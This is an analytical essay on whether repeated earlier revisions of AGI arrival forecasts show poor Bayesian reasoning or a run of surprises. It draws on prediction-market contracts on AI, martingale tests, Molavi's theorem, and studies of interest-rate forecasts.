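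A contract's resolution rule can have a large effect on its price. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that in July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Polymarket had a contract on whether any AI would win gold by the end of the year, yet the last trades listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* priced Yes at 0.1 cents. This was probably because the rule relied on two outside competitions for AI systems, and neither company had won those.

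A Manifold market on the same achievement was about a disagreement between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The market would resolve to Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders complained in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the two men had described the event differently, and one noted that the market's price had diverged from those of similar markets.

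Christiano then explained how he would judge the result. The AI had to exist before the contest, finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and solve enough problems, with no partial credit. He also said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if the AI had been allowed until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems. A trader who learned that the stricter reading applied should have lowered her probability.

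A price change that follows a clarification of the resolution rules belongs in the test if the clarification settles a question that traders were already uncertain about, because an efficient price should already allow for both readings. If the clarification replaces the old rule with a new one, the change isn't a revision, as on Metaculus.

### Two AI contracts

The olympiad market's price history is incomplete, but its large moves give a rough idea of its movement. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the price rose by 20 and 30 percentage points around reports that a DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard. It was later at 82%, and then at 45% shortly before the 2025 contest. If it went from there to 100%, these moves alone add up to:

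0.2² + 0.3² + 0.37² + 0.55² ≈ 0.57

A good forecaster's expected movement is at most 0.25, whatever the starting price, so the observed movement of 0.57 is more than twice what a good forecaster would expect on average. But a movement this large could still happen by chance up to 44% of the time (0.25/0.57). The sample is also biased, because it contains only the moves that people found worth recording. Some of the fall from 82% may reflect the confusion about the rule.

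A contract with several outcomes allows a cleaner calculation, because the tester can add up movement and uncertainty over all of them. Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7?* was a contract on which model would lead a public leaderboard on that date in 2026. The table compares two saved copies of the page, with "under 1%" counted as 1%.

| Outcome | Earlier price | Later price | Squared change | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
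| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 56% | 10% | 0.212 | 0.246 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 31% | 62% | 0.096 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Other | 9.9% | 26.2% | 0.027 | 0.089 | 0.193 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 2.1% | under 1% | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Sum | | | 0.334 | 0.570 | 0.529 |

The favourite fell from 56% to 10%, and the movement was about eight times the uncertainty reduction of 0.041. This ratio does not by itself show that traders overreacted. A trader who accepted the earlier prices should have expected a total movement of 0.570 by the time the contract resolved, and only 0.334 had occurred so far. If Claude Opus 5 (max) went on to win, the final jump would add 0.223, bringing the total to 0.557, close to the expected amount.

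The early prices may not have meant much, since traders had exchanged only about $3,200 by the time of the first copy. They had exchanged $16,304 by the time Polymarket showed the later prices.

### Data for a proper test

The test result could easily depend on which contracts are chosen. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reported that Polymarket's price for a GPT-5.5 release by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% in a week after a leak. OpenAI released the model on 23 April, and the price went to 100%. The movement was 0.089 and the uncertainty reduction was 0.230, which looks like underreaction. But if the model had come out a day late, the fall from 93% to zero would have raised the movement to 0.949. News articles tend to cover contracts whose prices surge before a release, so a fair sample has to include contracts where the release didn't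 happen by the deadline.

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, and Fan and colleagues collected all 1.24 billion trades up to September 2026. For a test on AI, a researcher would need every resolved AI contract, including those that resolved to No, with the full text of its rules and the date of any clarification. The researcher should choose a starting point for each contract in advance, such as the first day on which trading volume passed a set amount. The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell would be less noisy than the price of the last trade.

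Fake trading also needs attention. In the geopolitical markets Fan and colleagues studied, wash trades, in which accounts trade back and forth without really changing their positions, appeared to make up 13.8% of the shares traded.

The attack on Iran settled 18 open contracts at once, and a model release can likewise settle every contract with a later deadline, so a researcher should count contracts settled by the same event as one observation. The weekly leaderboard contracts would help because they resolve quickly, which leaves little time for interest to distort the price, but the same model may lead for many weeks, so even those results are not fully independent.

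Contracts on AGI itself are the least suitable for these tests because few, if any, have resolved, they tie up money for years, and their rules leave the most room for dispute. A test on the contracts that do resolve would mainly show how traders respond to news about next week's leaderboard or the next model release, which may be quite different from how they revise their views about the next decade.

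## Poor reasoning or a run of surprises

Written out in full, the complaint about AGI forecasters has four premises:

1. Forecast AGI dates moved earlier many times in a row.
2. Such a run would be very unlikely if the forecasters' revisions averaged zero.
3. A forecaster whose revisions don't average zero isn't updating as a Bayesian should.
4. The forecasters could have noticed the pattern at the time and moved sooner.

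If all four premises are true, the forecasters reasoned badly. But the first holds only for certain years, since the large falls on Metaculus came in 2022 and 2023, and in 2025 several forecasters moved their estimates later. The other three are also weaker than they sound.

### One history is one draw

Take the forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2035 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2095. Suppose she reads five studies instead of one. Each has a 70% chance of pointing to the right year, and they make their mistakes independently. If AGI will arrive in 2035, the chance that all five point to 2035 is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If it will arrive in 2095, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Overall, she should expect such a run with probability:

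0.6 × 0.168 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 10%

Five coin tosses all come up heads only 3% of the time. Five studies in a row pointing to 2035 are more likely than that, because they all concern the same fact. Once the first has pointed to 2035, she gives the second a 61% chance of doing the same. If all five do, correct reasoning takes her probability of AGI by 2040 from 60% to 78%, 89%, 95%, 98% and then 99%.

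People also notice runs wherever they occur in a record. If she reads eight studies, the chance that some five in a row point to 2035 is about 19%. The first five of Lifland's eight revisions were falls, but nobody had decided in advance to look at the first five.

An event with a 10% chance could still be good evidence of a fault if a bad forecaster would produce it much more often, but whether she would depends on the fault. Suppose another forecaster reads the same five studies but always moves half as far as she should. Her revisions go in the same directions as the good forecaster's, so her chance of a run is also 10%, and we can't tell the two forecasters apart by seeing a run.

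A third forecaster reads only one study and takes five steps to absorb it. If the study points to 2035, which has a 54% chance, she will move towards 2035 five times in a row. Suppose we thought there was a 30% chance that a forecaster had this habit, and otherwise assumed that she was a good forecaster reading five studies. After seeing five moves in a row towards 2035, we should raise that 30% to about 69%.

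So the news between the revisions matters more than the run itself. Lifland gave different reasons for most of the five times his forecast fell, though he was unsure he remembered two of the reasons correctly. This pattern fits several pieces of news better than one piece that he absorbed slowly.

### Why AI became the example

Critics complained about AGI dates because those dates had moved a long way. Suppose 20 technologies each have one good forecaster, who faces the odds above and gets news unrelated to the others'. There is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 forecasters moves their date earlier five times in a row. Critics will then complain about any forecast with such a run and not mention the rest.

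Predicted dates for self-driving cars moved later instead. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Ford announced that it would supply cars without steering wheels to ride-hailing services by 2021. Tesla and Ford missed these deadlines, and other companies postponed theirs. A critic who followed only these dates might have concluded that people who forecast technology are predictably too optimistic. The comparison is rough, because the companies were promoting products and nobody was scoring them for accuracy. But a long run of revisions can go in either direction, depending on the technology.

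The questions in the 2022 tournament were fixed before anyone knew the results, so selection by later critics can't explain why forecasters expected too little progress on AI benchmarks. The same forecasters expected too much progress on clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they had no general habit of underestimating technology. Selection by critics weakens the evidence from forecasts of AGI dates much more than the evidence from the tournament.

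People also remember forecast dates for AI selectively. The fall to 2033 in April 2022 became famous, but few people mention that the Metaculus dates had drifted later throughout 2021.

### A Bayesian with the wrong model

A forecaster may have followed Bayes's rule even if a large and fairly chosen record shows that her revisions don't average zero. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, a later version of *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, proved that almost any pattern of beliefs fits a Bayesian with a mistaken model of the evidence.

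The theorem assumes the easiest possible conditions for the tester. A large number of forecasters start with the same beliefs, interpret evidence in the same way and receive independent signals from the same source. The tester sees all their beliefs perfectly, both before and after the signals, but can't see which signals the forecasters thought they might receive. Even so, if there are finitely many possible outcomes and the forecasters initially gave each one some chance, no pattern of later beliefs can prove that they aren't Bayesians.

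In Molavi's example, a forecaster starts at 50% and her probability always rises. It goes to 80% a quarter of the time and to 100% the rest of the time, for an average of 95%. This looks like an obvious failure. But suppose she had expected to rise to 80% with probability 12.5%, to rise to 100% with probability 37.5%, and to get bad news that would take her down to 5% with probability 50%. Her expected later forecast was then:

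0.125 × 80% + 0.375 × 100% + 0.5 × 5% = 50%

The forecaster reasoned correctly within her own model, but she mistakenly expected bad news that never comes. Her starting forecast could even have been correct. In the version that Molavi works out, the event happens half the time whichever signal she gets, so the news that moved her forecast so much carried no information about the event.

An AGI forecaster could be in a similar position. Before each new model came out, she might have thought it was as likely to disappoint as to impress, and then been impressed every time. Each revision would have surprised her, even if someone with a better understanding of AI could have predicted it.

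The theorem does rule out a forecaster coming to believe in something to which she had given no chance. For quantities with no upper limit, such as dates, it rules out slightly more. Molavi shows in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that the original belief must be a blend of the average later belief and some other belief. In the example, 50% is an equal blend of 95% and 5%. Later beliefs therefore cannot have heavier tails than the original, meaning much more probability on extreme values. A forecaster who moves her AGI date earlier usually gives less probability to the distant future, so she can easily meet this condition.

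Further assumptions make a test possible again. Every martingale test relies on the usual one, that the forecaster knows how often each kind of evidence turns up. Molavi also discusses a weaker assumption, from work by Shmaya and Yariv. The forecaster may have the odds wrong, but she must consider possible exactly those signals that really are possible. In that case, her probability can't rise after every signal. The forecaster in the example fails this test because her probability rises from 50% to either 80% or 100%.

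The weaker test requires knowing every way the evidence could have turned out, but for AGI we have seen only one history. AI progress might have stalled in 2023, and the fact that it didn't stall doesn't show that forecasters were wrong to consider it possible. Asking forecasters in advance what evidence they expect solves this problem. According to Molavi, following their beliefs for longer doesn't solve it, and neither does observing some of their evidence, because they may also have had evidence that the tester never saw.

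But a forecaster who expects disappointing AI systems for ten years and keeps getting impressive ones should begin to doubt her model of AI progress. She will if she follows Bayes's rule and gave a better model some chance at the start. If she gave it none, she can be perfectly consistent and never learn, which most people would call bad reasoning. The important questions are therefore whether her starting model was reasonable and how quickly she could have discovered that it was wrong.

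### Patterns that show only afterwards

Lewellen and Shanken, in *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency*, show how perfectly rational people can produce a predictable pattern. In their model, investors own a share whose dividend varies randomly around a fixed average. The investors don't know that average, so they estimate it from past dividends.

Suppose the true average dividend is 5 cents a year and the interest rate is 5%, so the share is really worth $1. After 19 years, dividends happen to have averaged 6 cents, and the price is $1.20. The next dividend will be 5 cents on average, which would lower the average so far to 5.95 cents and the price to $1.19. Anyone who knew the true average would expect the price to fall by a cent. The investors expect a dividend of 6 cents, so they expect no change, and for them the price is a martingale.

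A researcher who looks back over a long record will find that high prices tended to fall and low prices tended to rise. The investors couldn't have profited from this, because they didn't know whether 6 cents was high or low. People who look back at AGI forecasts from 2020 have a similar advantage, since they know how fast AI progressed afterwards.

The problem is worse when there are many indicators. *Market efficiency in the age of big data* (2021) studies investors who must learn how much each of many company characteristics matters. Even though these investors learn as Bayesians, tests on past data are highly likely to find predictable returns. In 2020, an AI forecaster could have looked at spending on computing power, benchmark scores, surveys of researchers or the history of earlier AI booms. It is much easier now to tell which deserved the most attention.

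Lewellen and Shanken's investors start with almost no information, so their prices tend to reverse. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) offers a closer parallel to the AGI dates. It studies professional forecasts of the three-month US Treasury bill rate from 1981 to 2019. Rates fell over most of that period, and forecasters kept predicting rates that were too high, by an average of 0.7 percentage points for forecasts a year ahead. They also underreacted. When they revised their forecast for three quarters ahead by one point, the actual rate ended up, on average, about 0.6 points further in the same direction than the revised forecast implied. Individual forecasts had the same faults, with somewhat less underreaction, so averaging across people explains little of this.

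Farmer and colleagues asked whether Bayesians could have made these errors. They simulated forecasters who treat the interest rate as the sum of a permanent part and a temporary part but don't know how much each contributes. The simulated forecasters start learning in 1951, when the Federal Reserve stopped holding rates down to help the government finance its war debt. At first they think the permanent part hardly moves, which was sensible because rates had been stable for most of American history under the gold and silver standards.

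When rates later moved a long way and stayed there, the simulated forecasters treated too much of each change as temporary. They then showed the same bias and underreaction as the professionals over the same decades. They learned slowly because quarterly changes provide very little information about the long run. In another simulation, where the researchers knew the true process, the learners were still far from the truth after 70 years. They underreacted if they initially believed that changes were less lasting than they really were, and overreacted if they made the opposite mistake.

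When an impressive model appears, AI forecasters face much the same question of whether progress has sped up permanently or only temporarily. A forecaster who remembered earlier booms that ended in disappointment had reason to expect a temporary speedup. If the speedup was permanent, she would have moved her predicted date earlier again and again.

This is a good reason not to infer irrationality from one-sided revisions, but it doesn't establish that AGI forecasters were rational. Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the professionals' errors, then argued that those beliefs were reasonable. They showed that a Bayesian could have made similar errors. They also note that people learn quickly about things that follow a regular pattern or soon return to normal. Benchmark forecasts resolve every year and give much more feedback than AGI dates, so slow learning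 is a weaker excuse for repeated errors on MMLU than for a date that moved from 2050 to 2033.

### Whether extrapolation would have worked

If forecasters could have seen the pattern at the time, a rule based only on their past revisions should have predicted the later ones. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, make this a condition for rejecting rationality. They found that regressions in the economic literature often fail it, because they fit the data used to estimate them but wouldn't have improved later forecasts.

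One reason is that the errors change. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports that forecasters of US inflation did not keep making the same errors between 1970 and 2021. Farmer and colleagues also cite a study in which adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its forecasts worse.

Lifland's medians and the Metaculus dates for weak AGI allow a rough version of this check. Both records begin with three falls. Suppose someone noticed this and then predicted each later revision using only the ones before it. She could predict no change, the average of all the earlier revisions, or the latest revision multiplied by the slope estimated from them (without an intercept). The table shows each rule's typical error in years (the square root of its average squared error).

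| Rule for the next revision | Lifland (5 revisions) | Metaculus weak AGI (7 revisions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Average of earlier revisions | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Slope times latest revision | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Extrapolating the average fall would have worked very badly in both cases. For Lifland, predictions from the slope were slightly more accurate than expecting no change, but five revisions are too few to rule out luck. For Metaculus, they were much less accurate, almost entirely because of one prediction. In 2023, when the median was January 2026, the slope predicted a further fall of 6.6 years, to 2019. Instead, the median moved more than a year later, and nothing in the past revisions would have warned of this.

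Even a rule that did predict later revisions wouldn't settle whether the forecasters reasoned poorly or met a run of surprises. Lewellen and Shanken describe a trading rule in which an investor holds a share only while its average dividend so far is below some fixed level, and otherwise keeps the money in a savings account. Averaged over all the ways the dividends could have turned out, this rule makes a profit using only information available at the time. Yet a rational investor who doesn't know the true average dividend has no reason to expect a profit from it.

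Interest rates illustrate the same difficulty. The bias in interest-rate forecasts is one of the few patterns that passed Eva and Winkler's test, but Farmer and colleagues also reproduced it with Bayesian learners. Success on new data shows that someone could have improved the forecasts, but it does not show whether the forecasters should have known how.

### The case for a real fault

Carlsmith gives the best argument that many people did reason badly, and it doesn't depend on a streak. He noticed that people became much more worried about AI after trying a new model, even if they had expected a model that good. He was writing about the risk of catastrophe, but the argument applies equally to dates.

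Carlsmith blamed the gap between knowing something in the abstract and seeing it. He had expected language models to improve quickly and had no theory of why the trend would change, but he was still shaken when he first used the models of 2023. When researchers published a paper that April about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party, Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. He considered this a mistake, because a year earlier he would have said that someone was very likely to build such a thing.

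People who expect to revise their estimates in a particular direction when they see stronger AI should therefore revise them now. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for this risk. She thinks there is a 10% chance that one will do so within ten years, and that this would raise her estimate above 1%. Her estimate today should then be above 0.1% (10% of 1%), which contradicts the figure she gave.

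None of the defences above helps her. We don't have to guess at her model, because she has told us what evidence she expects and how she would respond to it. We don't need hindsight either, because her numbers are inconsistent before any evidence arrives.

Carlsmith allowed that the argument works only for people who trust their later judgement more than their present one. Someone with a fear of flying, for example, knows that a crash will seem more likely to her once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't adopt that fear in advance. Carlsmith mostly trusted his later judgement, because he would have seen more of AI by then. He had also more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it in 2021. He wasn't sure he had received enough new evidence to justify the change, and thought he might simply have been wrong.

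The second reason to suspect a fault is that underreaction is common. Fifty of Nordhaus's fifty-one correlations were positive, so any forecaster whose revisions keep going the same way deserves some initial suspicion. But *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) describes experiments in which people underreacted to signals when they judged the underlying situation and overreacted to the same signals when they revised forecasts of future outcomes. An AGI forecaster has to judge how fast AI is really progressing and then turn that judgment into a date, so she could make both errors, and it isn't obvious which would be larger.

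The third reason is that much of the evidence was public. By 2020, researchers had published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's performance improves with its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. Carlsmith knew people who took the scaling laws seriously and acted on them. The drift towards later Metaculus dates in 2021 is therefore hard to explain as a run of surprises, unless forecasters saw discouraging news that nobody now remembers.

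Still, the public trends didn't all point to an early date. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalled that some people extended this trend and calculated that a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. They concluded that growth would have to stop before then and that, unless AGI came first, a slump in AI would follow. But computing power was doubling only about every 6 to 10 months, so the growth could last longer than they thought. They had paid attention to the evidence but relied on a mistaken measurement.

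The most convincing examples of poor reasoning are therefore specific forecasts that conflicted with the forecaster's own beliefs or with something easy to look up. Hypermind's forecasters predicted a lower MMLU score than two published methods already implied, and Carlsmith's 5% estimate conflicted with how worried he expected to be. Nobody has shown such a conflict for the overall shift toward earlier predicted dates for AGI.

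### Tests that could tell them apart

A forecaster who has been surprised makes large revisions after events she thought unlikely, while one who has to see things before she believes them does so after events she expected. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask each forecaster in advance how likely an event is and what her forecast will be if it happens. If she says that an impressive model is likely, and then revises by far more than she predicted when it arrives, surprise about the model can't explain the revision, and she would need to point to some other news.

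The AI Futures Project left a partial record of this kind when it gave a chance of less than 4% to the acceleration that later moved its dates. One such event is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because a forecaster who correctly gives 4% to each of 20 independent events has a 56% chance of seeing at least one happen. She has less than a 1% chance of seeing four or more, so a longer list of events she had called unlikely would soon show whether they happened too often.

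Researchers can also ask people to forecast their own forecasts. In 2022 Yudkowsky wondered whether a Metaculus forecast of what the same forecast would be three years later might be saner than the original. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance but expects, on average, to give it 48% a year from now. Those answers are inconsistent, and researchers can see this without waiting a year. The question has to be about a probability, because even a good forecaster can expect her median date to move.

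If her expected forecast does equal her present one, we can test over the next few years whether she understands her own revisions. Her later probabilities should be above the middle of the range she predicted about as often as below it. If they are nearly always above it, she was consistent but had the wrong model of the evidence. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) provides the theory behind this test. It links the way a person updates and the beliefs she expects to hold later to the incorrect model that would explain both. The tester in Molavi's theorem has no information about those expected beliefs.

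People's predictions of their own future forecasts can also reveal overreaction. Carlsmith wrote that his level of worry varied from day to day. Someone at 20% contradicts herself if she expects to go up to 30% and back ten times. If her forecasts are consistent, she gives each rise from 20% to 30% a chance of at most 2/3, and each fall back to 20% a chance of at most 7/8. The chance of ten round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%.

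Finally, researchers need many questions chosen before anyone's forecasts move, including some about technologies that may disappoint. More AI questions alone won't be enough. Suppose revisions over a year have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the correlation between any two AI questions is 0.3 because the same new models affect both. With 100 such questions, the standard error of the average revision is 5.5 points, compared with one point if the questions were independent. The 100 questions give about as much information as three independent ones, and 1,000 would be hardly any better. Only more years, or questions on other subjects, would add much information.

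If forecasters' probabilities on AI questions kept rising for several more years while those on other subjects showed no drift, bad luck would become an implausible explanation. The self-forecasts would then help identify the cause. A slow learner expects no change on average and is surprised each time, whereas someone who holds back her real opinion to protect her reputation expects her published number to rise.
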